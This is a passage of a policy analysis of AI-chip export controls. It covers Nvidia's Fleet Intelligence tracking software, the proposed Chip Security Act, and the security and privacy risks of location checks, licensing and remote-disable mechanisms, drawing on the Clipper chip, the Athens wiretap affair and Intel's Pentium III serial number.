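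The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's lobby group, took a harder line on the bill. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), issued at the start of March, association president John Neuffer said members could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He added that rushing costly and unproven features into law could undermine global trust in American chips. Nvidia is a member of the association, and its own tool was three months old at the time.

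Neuffer's word "new" was fair, and "untested" was partly fair, because the early customers who tried Nvidia's software, including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, were willing. "Potentially infeasible" is the hardest to defend, because Neuffer was speaking for an industry whose largest AI chip company was already distributing software that could indicate a chip's country. The phrase does fit data centres whose owners deliberately keep them off the internet, where a chip can't answer a landmark server. It may also fit smaller chipmakers that lack Nvidia's attestation technology.

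According to Foster, Nvidia's private view was that "of course" it could do what the bill asked, which makes its public position look worse. But Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, and he says Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing. Bot Mutiny reports that he also didn't ask them why the company wasn't adopting the measures voluntarily. Still, the evidence that Nvidia could comply depends little on his memory. He had told Reuters much earlier that the technology was largely built into Nvidia's chips already, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

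What Foster heard may be consistent with what Neuffer said. Nvidia's engineers may have meant that they could locate the chips of customers who cooperate, while Neuffer may have been thinking of a mandate covering every exported chip, including those held by smugglers. Lawmakers would have benefited from hearing that distinction. According to Newsroom America, the private acknowledgment went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly.

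By October 2026, Nvidia was questioning whether its Fleet Intelligence software was needed to stop chip smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked whether the software could do so, Nvidia declined to answer directly and called known diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has. A few weeks later, it began requiring some customers to use the software.

### How the software became compulsory

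Nvidia tightened its terms in stages during November 2026. Computing providers in South-East Asia must now register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited on 6 November in Tom's Hardware's article *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A provider that refused would lose a valuable status, but not necessarily its supply of chips.

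Nvidia also requires foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. For example, a Singapore company that earns $60 million from Chinese customers and $40 million from everyone else would have to turn away about $22 million of Chinese business if it found no new customers elsewhere.

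The revenue limit covers rentals that location checks can't detect, such as a Chinese company renting a chip that never leaves Singapore. It is blunt, because a provider could still earn almost half its revenue from China. It is also intrusive in a way the tracking isn't, because a provider can hardly prove where its revenue comes from without showing someone its customer list, or at least its customers' nationalities. A neocloud has commercial reasons to be nervous about giving Nvidia such a list, since Nvidia sells chips to its competitors and runs its own cloud service.

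On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require non-US neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. The passage announcing the requirement gives no deadline and no penalty for refusing.

The timing seems significant, since Huang was due before Congress the next day. Bloomberg described the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Earlier in November, new BIS rules on remote access had also required companies to get a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Nvidia said it would apply those rules worldwide, and it asked Congress to give them a firmer basis in law.

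Nvidia's requirement covers less than the Chip Security Act would. It appears to depend on where a cloud company is from, so a Malaysian neocloud in Johor would have to use the software but an American one there would not. It also leaves out manufacturers, universities and other foreign buyers that run chips for themselves, which would give smugglers a reason to use one of them as a front.

Fleet Intelligence covered about 100,000 chips when Nvidia announced the rule, fewer than the Center for a New American Security's median estimate of how many chips were smuggled in 2024.

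### What the software collects

A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia (2026), the agent records how busy each chip is, along with its power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors. It also monitors the server's ordinary processor, disks, network traffic, drivers and containers, which are the packages in which operators run software. Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machines and their condition. Customers can check this because the code is public and the agent can write its output to a file.

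Normally the agent sends its readings to Nvidia's cloud, and the customer sees them on a dashboard. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default storage period of 365 days, which the customer can change. That makes sense for an optional maintenance tool, but for an export audit Nvidia would need to set a minimum. Otherwise, a neocloud trying to hide a violation could choose a storage period that ended before the audit.

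On the newest chips, the service also runs attestation daily or when the customer asks. Nvidia says the agent sends the chip's signed report to the company's attestation service, which compares it with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

A pass shows that the chip is real and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, but not where the chip is. The software estimates location by timing messages between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers, according to Reuters reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. This is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, which usually gets the country right.

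The dashboard also groups machines into "compute zones" such as a data centre, a state or a country. Customers create these zones and assign machines to them, and the dashboard lists newly enrolled machines as unassigned. An entry for Johor therefore shows only that somebody put the machine in a group called Johor. An auditor would need the timing data to test whether the machine is there.

Older chips present a larger problem because Fleet Intelligence runs without attestation on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The agent's code is public, so a dishonest operator could in principle alter it to send plausible readings for chips that are no longer there. This would be a software version of the dummy servers prosecutors described in the $2.5 billion case, and it would work best for the models involved in the Texas smuggling case.

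Three parties may see the data. The neocloud sees its own dashboard. Nvidia holds the records on its servers, and says it also gathers anonymous information about faults from all its users to help predict failures. BIS may see records at the audit. Nvidia describes customers using the tool to verify their chips for BIS, which suggests that officials will see records at intervals rather than watch a live feed.

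Nvidia couldn't use Fleet Intelligence to switch off its chips even if the service showed they were in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. The agent only reads information and doesn't change the server's settings. An operator can also remove the agent, and then Nvidia learns only that the readings have stopped. Nvidia can still refuse to sell that operator any more chips.

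### Is it still consent?

Reber accepted monitoring if the user knew about it and consented. The new rule still meets the first condition, because Nvidia has announced it publicly and published the agent's code. Whether it meets the second depends on the consequences of refusing. In December 2025, a customer could refuse without consequence. In early November 2026, a provider in South-East Asia that refused would have lost the chance of official partner status. A foreign neocloud that refuses now will presumably lose its supply of chips, although Nvidia hasn't said so explicitly.

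Suppliers often attach conditions to sales, and some buyers will gladly agree to them. Richard Rudometkin is a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia hardware and has a hub in Malaysia. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), he said that if promising to use Nvidia's tool helped get customers approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". The company would be consenting in exchange for help getting its customers approved. Rudometkin also worried that the new US rules were "vilifying an entire region" and putting honest customers through another layer of checks.

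The bargain looks worse for a neocloud that has borrowed heavily to build a business renting out Nvidia's chips. It can't easily switch to another supplier, and Nvidia knows this. The announcement also doesn't limit the requirement to future purchases. If Nvidia applies it to chips that customers bought before November 2026, it will be changing the terms after they paid. The neocloud installs the agent, but many of the readings come from its tenants' work, and the tenants may never have agreed to this.

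Customers probably consent to the rule as a matter of contract law, but the software is no longer optional in the sense Reber meant. Nvidia still has no way to shut down a customer's chips remotely. But it now wants tracking software on the chips of foreign companies that rent them out, and it may not sell more chips to a company that removes the software.

### Nvidia's interests and its best reply

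Nvidia had a lot of money at stake in China while it opposed built-in controls, and a chip that reported to the US government would have been harder to sell there. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported that the company expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion in a single quarter when the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% fee to the US government.

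Its customers elsewhere mattered too. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, had contracts worth $13.3 billion, according to documents described in Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026). By late November 2026, Congress was close to passing a tracking law and senators were asking how Nvidia's best chips had reached China, so refusing to track anyone had become riskier for the company than agreeing to do it. Nvidia's interests explain the timing of both positions well, but they don't show that either position is wrong.

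Nvidia can fairly say, as part of its defence, that Reber attacked kill switches and hardwired controls, and that Fleet Intelligence is neither. Fleet Intelligence can't stop a chip, its agent's code is open to inspection, and an owner can uninstall it.

Nvidia could add that a supplier's rule differs from a government's. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* makes the general case that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but that a federal mandate would suggest Washington was taking control of American AI technology, and buyers would start to doubt that technology. A company can also correct a faulty rule within weeks, or apply it only to the customers that most concern the company, while a law is slow to change.

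This is a good argument against a badly drafted law, but it is less convincing as an argument that Nvidia's own rule leaves trust intact, because Nvidia says the software will serve BIS audits and announced the rule just before congressional hearings. A buyer in Jakarta who fears American surveillance has little reason to worry less if the demand comes from a company in California rather than from a law. Six companies, some of which sell location technology, also made the opposite prediction about trust, telling Congress in a letter that verification would bring faster export approvals and larger sales (NBC News, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). Foreign neoclouds' orders over the next year should be better evidence than either side's forecast.

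Foster says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check that the licence is valid before the chip can connect. Nvidia could use all the arguments Reber made in August 2025 to oppose that bill and still require Fleet Intelligence. It would find it harder to argue that a law requiring only location checks is unworkable, or that customers must always be free to refuse them.

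## Would a mandated control make chips less secure?

A mandated control would make AI chips less secure if it let someone stop them remotely, because an attacker could steal that power. A control that only reported a chip's location would add much less risk. Engineers who object to built-in controls often cite the history of wiretapping, as Reber did with the Clipper chip. That history is good evidence about what happens to powerful keys, but it is weaker evidence about location checks, which don't let anyone read a customer's data or give orders to a chip.

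### The Clipper chip

In the early 1990s, US law classed encryption products as munitions. Companies could sell them at home but needed a State Department licence to export them, and the government made clear it would not license encryption it couldn't break. In April 1993 it offered a compromise called key escrow. Companies could export strong encryption freely if it ran on a tamper-resistant chip, Clipper, and the government kept a copy of each chip's secret key.

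Only AT&T ever built a full product around the system. As the cryptographer Matt Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), in 1992 the company had announced a telephone encryptor that gave the government no access. Officials persuaded AT&T to use Clipper instead and agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the old ones.

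Each chip had a serial number and its own secret "unit key". Two escrow agencies each held a share of that key, and neither share was any use alone. A wiretap would have worked like this:

1. Two telephones agree on a temporary key for their call.
2. The chip encrypts a copy of the temporary key with its unit key. It adds its serial number and a checksum, then encrypts the whole package with a key common to all the chips.
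3. The chip at the other end tests the checksum and refuses to decrypt the call unless the package passes.
4. Investigators record the call, open the package with the common key and take the serial number to the two agencies.
5. Each agency returns its share. The shares together make the unit key, which unlocks the temporary key and therefore the call.

Because the unit key was split between two agencies, neither could decrypt a call alone. But the same key protected every call from a device, so investigators who had obtained it once could also decrypt any other calls they had recorded from that device.

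Blaze worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The National Security Agency (NSA), which had designed the system, gave him a card containing a related chip to experiment with. In 1994 he found that the test in step 3 was too weak. A user could produce a package that other chips would accept but that was worthless to investigators. The user could then use the NSA's strong encryption while avoiding the access the agency had built into it. The New York Times reported the story on its front page.

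In its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* (1994), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) replied that the flaw affected only the government's access and left users' privacy intact, and it quoted Blaze's own draft to that effect. It also said the trick took 28 minutes, too long for someone placing a call, and that criminals had easier options, such as buying a different device. The designers had known and accepted that a determined user could defeat the access feature.

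NIST was right that the best-known flaw in Clipper weakened the control without making users less safe. The flaw therefore isn't evidence that built-in controls endanger users, but it does raise doubt about whether a control can work when the person holding the chip wants it to fail.

Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even if its mechanism had been sound. The government would have had to guard a growing database of keys that any eavesdropper would want. Clipper also required a special chip at a time when software could encrypt messages for almost nothing. Critics didn't trust a cipher that the NSA had designed in secret, and they doubted that criminals would choose a telephone the government had said it could tap. Officials later proposed similar schemes called "key recovery", then gave up around 2000 and relaxed the export rules.

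A control on AI chips is less likely than Clipper to fail in the market. Clipper was voluntary, and buyers could use software instead. Software can't replace a Blackwell chip, so buyers who disliked a control would have to find another supplier or accept it.

### "Keys under doormats"

Governments returned to the idea in 2015, when FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron called for a way to read encrypted messages. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze, argued against it in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They identified three general problems, which apply to AI chips to very different degrees.

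They objected that access would reverse a practice called forward secrecy, in which a system deletes each temporary key after use so that a later theft can't expose old data. Location checks and usage licences don't raise this problem, because their keys only sign data and a thief couldn't use them to decrypt past work. A control that stored records of what customers had computed would raise it.

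Abelson and colleagues also argued that police access would make systems more complex, and that complexity creates flaws. They were considering hundreds of thousands of software developers adding features that police would use in secret, which makes testing hard. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and anyone could test a published location check. Licensing circuits are a bigger worry because, as the group warned, fixing security faults in hardware already in use is expensive and often infeasible, so a mistake in those circuits could last as long as the chip.

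The objection that carries over best to chips is that a single key that opens everything is worth a great deal of effort to steal. Engineers would normally keep such a key offline or divide it among several holders, but the police wanted access faster than either method would allow. Abelson and colleagues pointed to the then-recent theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, where one agency's poor security had exposed the staff of many others. Government security remains a reasonable worry. In September 2026 the FBI was hunting hackers who had stolen its employees' sensitive data (McLaughlin, 2026, *FBI hunting the hackers who stole its employees' sensitive data*).

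Comey said the FBI wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules, and that companies would handle the security risks better by designing access in from the start than by improvising it later. This is sensible advice for anyone who has already decided to build a control. However, Abelson and colleagues report that when the NSA examined telephone switches designed for lawful wiretapping, it found security problems in every one that makers had submitted. The result would be stronger evidence with a comparison, since switches without a wiretap feature may have had problems too.

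### Two break-ins

The clearest case of intruders exploiting a lawful wiretap system comes from Greece. In 2004 and 2005 someone tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including those of the prime minister, several cabinet ministers and an employee of the US embassy. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis used parliamentary testimony and company documents to reconstruct how this happened.

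Vodafone had never bought the wiretapping option for its switches, but in early 2003 a routine upgrade from the manufacturer, Ericsson, installed the part that copies calls. The upgrade did not include the program in which staff record each warrant. In a complete system, an auditor can check active taps against those records, but Vodafone had none. The intruders added hidden software that switched on the dormant copying function and sent copies of the calls to their own phones.

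The scheme was discovered only because some text messages were not delivered and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find out why. The Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. Two years after the discovery, Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote that nobody knew who had done it.

A chipmaker might build a kill switch into every chip and promise to leave it off, or to turn it on only in exported chips. Vodafone's wiretapping function was also supposed to be off, and an owner who thinks a feature is inactive has little reason to watch it.

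Spinellis (2007) notes in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that Blaze and Steven Bellovin, another signatory of *Keys under doormats*, concluded that wiretap functions become inviting targets. Bellovin also stressed the importance of logs and procedures, and Spinellis agreed that Vodafone's were severely lacking. Better records might have exposed the taps within days. Early detection helps with spying, where the damage grows over months, but it would help less with a stop command, which does most of its damage before anyone reads the log.

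The hacks by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group, are a more recent example, though people often overstate what they prove. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the group had hacked AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The hackers may have spent months inside the systems that handle court-approved wiretaps, according to Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024). A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires US telephone companies to make wiretaps possible. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said the openings the hackers used probably existed because of that law (Axios' *What you need to know about the Salt Typhoon hack* (2024)).

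The official account is narrower. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. They did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. By April 2025, the hackers were known to have breached at least nine companies and their wiretap-request systems, according to Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025).

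American telephone networks had many other weaknesses. A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 found "major structural vulnerabilities" in them, as Gallagher (2026) describes in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*. The networks might therefore have been hacked even without the wiretapping law. Still, Salt Typhoon shows that a store of information about police surveillance attracts foreign spies, who may reach it through other weaknesses. CISA also kept its report from the public for four years, despite pressure from Congress. Owners of AI chips would want a firmer promise that officials would disclose flaws in a mandated control.

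Neither case shows how often such systems fail. Telephone companies in many countries have run them for decades, and even Abelson and colleagues describe the known abuses as "a small but troubling number".

### What would a thief gain from each key?

The damage someone could do with a stolen key to an AI chip control depends on what the control does. Some controls provide information, as a wiretap does, while others are used to authorize a chip's operation or send it commands.

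**Location checks.** A thief who stole the key that a landmark server uses to prove its identity could send false timings to the regulator, and perhaps time the chips' replies to learn roughly where they are. A smuggler would pay for false timings that made a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. It would be harder for the thief to frame an honest owner. For example, suppose a chip in Johor answers the real server in Singapore within 1 millisecond, which puts it within about 100 km of that server. If the thief's fake server in Hong Kong reports a 2-millisecond reply, that would put the chip within 200 km of Hong Kong. Singapore and Hong Kong are about 2,600 km apart, so officials would know that one report was false.

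None of this stops the chip from working. A false report could still hurt the chip's owner if officials responded by blocking further sales, and under region locking, a false report could shut the chip down.

Under **usage licensing**, someone who steals a licence-signing key can approve chips that the authority wants to stop. In a well-designed scheme, the thief can't take away permission a chip already has, so the theft defeats the control without directly harming honest owners.

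Owners could be harmed after the key is stolen. In Petrie's design, the manufacturer hard-wires the matching public key into the chip, so the authority could not load a new one into chips it had already licensed. Smugglers could go on licensing their own chips whether or not the authority kept using the stolen key, but if it stopped, honest owners' licenses would run out. A designer could reduce this problem by building in spare keys, but that would create more secrets to guard.

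An attacker could stop chips without the key by keeping the licensing authority offline until the chips' licences expired. Short licences make such an outage much more dangerous because engineers have less time to restore the service. If chips renew 30-day licences ten days early, engineers have ten days before the first chip stops, but with one-hour licences they have less than an hour.

With remote disable, a thief who steals the key gains the authority's power to shut down chips, as Reber warned, because every chip that accepts the key will carry out a properly signed stop command. The thief might be a criminal who wants a ransom, a hostile state or an employee of the authority with a grudge. If the command blew fuses inside the chip, nobody could reverse it.

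If each chip had its own disable key, a stolen key would not work on other chips. But the authority would then need a database of all the keys, much like the one that worried Clipper's critics.

| Stolen key | What the thief could do to owners | What the thief could do to the control |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark server's key | Send false reports, and perhaps learn rough locations | Help smuggled chips pass the check |
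| Licence-signing key | Little directly, but chips may stop if the authority abandons the key | License any chip |
| Disable key | Stop every chip that trusts the key | Force the authority to retire the switch |

The engineers' objection is therefore strongest against remote disable, weaker against licensing, where the main danger is an outage, and weakest against a signed location reply. For a remote disable that works by letting licences lapse, the objection is weaker than for other remote disables but stronger than for ordinary licensing.

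### Chipmakers already hold powerful keys

Supporters of controls can reply that owners already face this danger. Nvidia's chips accept firmware that Nvidia has signed, so anyone who stole the signing key could write a malicious update that stopped the chips or falsified their location. Thieves do steal such keys. Abelson and colleagues note that the malicious programs Stuxnet and Duqu 2 relied on code-signing keys issued to legitimate companies.

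This reply is convincing for location checks, which add little to the power that Nvidia's firmware key already gives its holder. It is less convincing for licensing and remote disable, because a company can guard a key much better if it rarely needs to use it. Nvidia can keep its firmware key offline and use it, with several people present, when a new version is ready. A data-centre owner can then try the update on a few machines before installing it on the rest.

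A licensing authority would not have that option. If it renewed a million chips' licences every day, it would have to produce about 12 signatures a second, around the clock. It would use a disable key far less often, but would need it at short notice, and the command would have to work without the owner's help. Many signatories of *Keys under doormats* had warned in a 1997 study about this kind of key, which is extremely sensitive and must always be available.

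A legal duty to build an off switch into chips would also change who wanted to use it. If a court asked Nvidia today to switch off a customer's chips, the company could answer that it had no way to do so without writing new firmware. It could no longer give that answer once the law had made it build the switch. Police forces, creditors and foreign ministries would all know the switch existed. Abelson and colleagues expected that if the United States or Britain demanded access to messages, other countries would follow, and China had already hinted that it might. A government that bought many AI chips could likewise demand its own disable key as a condition of sale.

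A mandated control would also attract spies. Abelson and colleagues recount that Chinese agents broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out whom the authorities were watching. A list of chips under suspicion would be just as useful to smugglers.

Such a law would not change the mathematics of the signatures, but it would give more people a reason to steal the signing key, bribe someone who held it or demand its use. Nobody can measure that increase in advance, but it would surely be larger for a stop command than for a daily report that a chip is still in Malaysia.

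### Can today's chips resist their owners?

Export controls have to work against smugglers, who have the chips in their hands. This is where the evidence is least encouraging for supporters.

Ansari cites RAND's 2024 study of Nvidia's H100, which found that the chip's security features protect cloud customers who share a machine but do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. At best, they make cheating somewhat more expensive. Ansari ran no new tests, and a study of the H100 can't show how well the newer Blackwell chips would resist attack.

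How much this matters depends on who is attacking. Ansari thinks existing techniques, such as signed firmware, can in principle deal with a company that only wants to avoid paying a fee or filing a report. A well-funded criminal group could mount some physical attacks with equipment already on sale. Ansari worries about such attacks on Petrie's licensing circuits, because the circuits are tiny and leave little room for the defences that bank-card makers have learned to add. A government with a specialist laboratory could probably defeat an individual chip, whatever its design.

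An expert who can break the control on one chip may not be able to do so profitably on thousands. If breaking each control cost a smuggler $20,000 and the chip brought in only $15,000 of extra profit, the control would have worked even though an expert could beat it. Ansari therefore argues for hardware that shows signs of tampering, which inspectors could look for later, much as nuclear inspectors do. But if someone finds a design flaw shared by every chip of a model, each attack after the first costs almost nothing. A manufacturer can correct faulty firmware, but a smuggler would have no reason to install the correction.

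Governments would need even stronger protection to rely on these features for a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examined whether rival states could check each other's large AI projects, even if one was determined to cheat. It found that security features inside chips face "severe security challenges" and that states might have to replace insecure chips. Monitoring devices attached outside the chips might be easier to add to existing machines, but states could probably get around both types of control until researchers made substantial progress. Baker and colleagues were still optimistic that these problems could be solved and outlined a plausible approach to each.

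A mandate can be technically possible without being effective. If smugglers can defeat a location check, it will mostly verify the locations of chips held by companies that already follow the rules. The check may still be worth having, since it costs little and would catch careless smugglers, but officials would be wrong to rely on it when approving riskier exports.

Opponents sometimes argue both that controls are too easy to defeat and that they give outsiders too much power. Both can be true of remote disable. If the hardware is poorly designed, a smuggler with a laboratory might cut the switch out of the chip, while a hospital's cloud provider, which would never tamper with its machines, would remain exposed to anyone who stole the key. The intended targets would escape the control, and law-abiding owners would still bear its risk. The same failure in a location check does much less harm,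 because honest owners lose little when a smuggler fakes a reply.

Stronger hardware would help with only part of this. It would make every control harder for an owner to remove, and it would help cloud customers, who rely on the same protected keys to prevent a data centre's operator from accessing their work. But it would not stop a thief with a valid disable key, because even a tamper-proof chip would carry out the thief's command just as it would the authority's.

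## What could the controls reveal about the people who use chips?

A location check would reveal little about a chip's users, but a control that inspected the chip's computations could show an authority almost everything they did with it. Civil libertarians worry about the officials and companies who would lawfully hold the keys to such controls, as well as about thieves who might steal them. Many also object on the grounds that a computer should be controlled by its owner. On that view, a chip that responds to a government's commands is objectionable even if it discloses only which country it is in.

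### Where, who and what

A regulator that pings a chip learns its network address as well as its rough location, because the landmark server needs the address to send its message. In a commercial data centre, the address leads to the operator, whose name the regulator probably already has. If the chip were in someone's flat, the internet provider could match the address to a subscriber, which would identify the owner much more precisely than the ping's timing would.

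The Center for AI Safety replies to privacy critics that location software can't show anyone which models a chip is training, what data it is processing or what computations it is running. That is true of location pings. The Center also says that companies like Nvidia already collect far more invasive data about their customers, but this is less reassuring, since a government can often demand what a company has collected.

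Finding out who uses a chip usually means asking the cloud company that rents it out. Ansari describes proposals modelled on banking rules, under which cloud companies would record a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. One version would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a legal threshold, without access to the customer's data or code. Even these totals could be sensitive, because anyone who saw a company's use rise from 50,000 chip-hours a month to 5 million could guess that it was training a large model.

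Checks on what a chip computes vary more in what they reveal. Neither a counter nor a classifier that detects AI training can reveal what a document says. But even at its reported 95% accuracy, the classifier can cause trouble for innocent people. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 customers, ten of whom are training AI models, and the classifier is right about 95% of each group. It would flag nine or ten of the trainers and about 50 other customers, so most of the people an inspector questioned would not have been training AI. Power readings alone are worse because they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they raise false alarms.

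The table assumes that a control on computation goes all the way to inspecting the work itself.

| User | Where the chip is | Who uses it | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The region of its data centre, perhaps including a site it hasn't announced | Its suppliers and the size of its projects | Trade secrets, including its models |
| University lab | Usually a campus everyone knows about | Researchers and foreign collaborators | Unpublished work |
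| Dissident group | Little if it rents; a city and a network address if it owns the machine | That the group exists, and who pays for it | Drafts, contacts and sources |
| Private person using a chatbot | Almost nothing, since the chip may be on another continent | Usually just the chatbot company's name | Questions about health, money or politics |

A promise that officials will never look at anyone's data is not enough for a dissident group, because its members are in danger as soon as an authority has their names, whatever they were computing. The promise would satisfy most companies, since a company might give its name freely and care only about protecting its models.

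### Ball's warning about inspecting computations

The best-known argument that on-chip controls would enable surveillance comes from Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who was then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre in Virginia. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) considered a domestic scheme in which chips would check the computations running on them for malicious uses of AI. He saw some appeal in this, because developers who release their models for anyone to download can't monitor how people use them, and a check in the chip would relieve them of any duty to try.

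He rejected the scheme because it would be "at the very least, a government-mandated security vulnerability" in all the most advanced AI hardware. At worst, he wrote, it would be a backdoor that let the government surveil all AI computing on those chips.

A mechanism that blocked harmful requests would make users vulnerable to surveillance because it would have to examine what they asked for. A chip processes numbers, and the arithmetic looks much the same whether a user has asked for a poem or for help making a poison. To tell the two apart, the mechanism would need to recover the text or run another model over it, and if it could do this for one user's request, it could do it for everyone's. Whether this became surveillance would depend on what information left the chip. A mechanism that silently refused harmful requests would send the government nothing, but whoever could update its firmware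 might later make it send reports.

Ball also predicted that inspection would push AI use into an underground market, because people could already run sophisticated models on their own computers. The users with the most to hide would move there first, leaving the government to watch everyone else.

None of this applies to a ping. Ball's paper also discusses chips that report their location, but his objection to them is that they would give adversaries more reason to build their own chips. After writing it, he joined the White House and helped draft its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification. The plan had many authors, so it isn't proof of Ball's own view, but people who cite him against the Chip Security Act are using an argument he made about something much more intrusive. Some designers of stronger controls accept his concern. The researcher davidad, who promotes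 FlexHEG, says an authority must not be able to use it for covert surveillance.

### Intel's serial number

People have objected to identifiable chips before. In January 1999 Intel announced that every Pentium III, its next processor for ordinary PCs, would carry a unique serial number that software could read. Intel hoped online shops would use the number to verify customers' identities.

Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US rights organisation, called the processor number "the computer equivalent of Social Security numbers", according to the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999). Websites already recognised visitors by leaving small files called cookies on their computers, but one site couldn't use another's cookies to identify a visitor. Every site would receive the same processor number, so a bookshop and a pharmacy could compare records and discover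 that they had a customer in common.

On 25 January three groups announced a boycott: Junkbusters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Privacy International. Their parody of Intel's logo read "Big Brother Inside". Users could turn the number off, but it came back on each time the computer restarted. CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999) reported that Intel agreed the same day to keep the number off unless the user turned it on. The organisers met Intel's executives three days later and decided that the change did not resolve their concerns, according to Tech Monitor.

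They had a technical reason to be dissatisfied, which Brian Gladman explained in Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK)'s *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*. The processor had one instruction that read the number and another that blocked further reading until the next restart. Intel's utility gave the blocking instruction while Windows was starting. Any program the user had installed could ask Windows to run some of its code before the utility blocked reading, and that code could read the number and keep it. PC makers could provide a stronger switch in the start-up settings, but Intel advised them to leave the number readable there by default, and few owners would have known how to change the setting.

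The ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, a digital-rights group in Washington) and two other groups warned in a letter to Intel's chief executive that websites might come to expect or even require people to identify themselves, whether the feature was on or off by default. A similar change later happened with Nvidia's monitoring software, which was optional at first and then became compulsory.

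Gladman had no objection in principle to a serial number, which he thought might help trace stolen processors, a use Intel did not seem to be pursuing. He opposed Intel making the decision for millions of owners, some of whom faced risks Intel had not considered. A writer in a repressive country might use two pseudonyms on one PC, and anyone who could read the processor's number could link the pseudonyms. Gladman thought British law would forbid reading the number against an owner's wishes, but he pointed out that intelligence agencies were among those likely to try and were often exempt from such laws.

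Intel released the Pentium III in February 1999 with the ID number still in it, and privacy advocates complained to the Federal Trade Commission (WSWS's *Privacy rights threatened by Intel's new computer chip* (1999)). Intel then left the number out of its next design. An unnamed Intel source told McCullagh that the gains "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us" (*Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (2000)).

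The campaign worked partly because the number threatened people's privacy at home. Sun Microsystems was already putting serial numbers in its UltraSparc processors, as The Newtown Bee noted, and these had caused no comparable uproar. Today's AI chips are more like Sun's than Intel's in this respect. An H100 identifies itself far more reliably than a Pentium III did, because it signs its messages, but it sits in a data centre and may serve thousands of strangers, so its identity can't be used to track any one of them across the internet.

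### Trusted computing

In the early 2000s the argument moved from serial numbers to attestation. Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD were promoting "trusted computing", a standard for PCs with an added security chip. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, considered Intel's serial number a first step towards this standard, and thought the bad publicity over the number had led Intel to look for partners.

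Anderson (2003), in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, described how trusted computing would work. As the PC starts, its security chip stores a digital fingerprint of the PC's hardware and software. If the fingerprint matches an approved state, the chip releases the keys to protected files. The chip can also send a distant company a certificate of that state, which the owner can't forge, so a film studio could send a film only to a PC running a player that blocked copying.

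Anderson argued that whoever controlled this system would gain enormous power, and he expected them to abuse it gradually. First, the police would get an order to delete a picture of child abuse from every PC. Then someone suing for libel would get an order to delete a document. Eventually a dictator's secret police would punish the author of a dissident leaflet by deleting everything she had ever written, including "her kids' birthday cards". He compared the project to the Soviet Union's attempt to register every typewriter. He also imagined a future American president with two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and another to turn off all its PCs, and asked which the Chinese would fear more.

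Owners could always switch the feature off, but Anderson thought this would help little, because the chip would then withhold the keys to their files and bank accounts. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement, called the technology "treacherous computing". In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he argued that even users who had studied the terms and found them tolerable would be foolish to accept, since the company could change them once people depended on the product.

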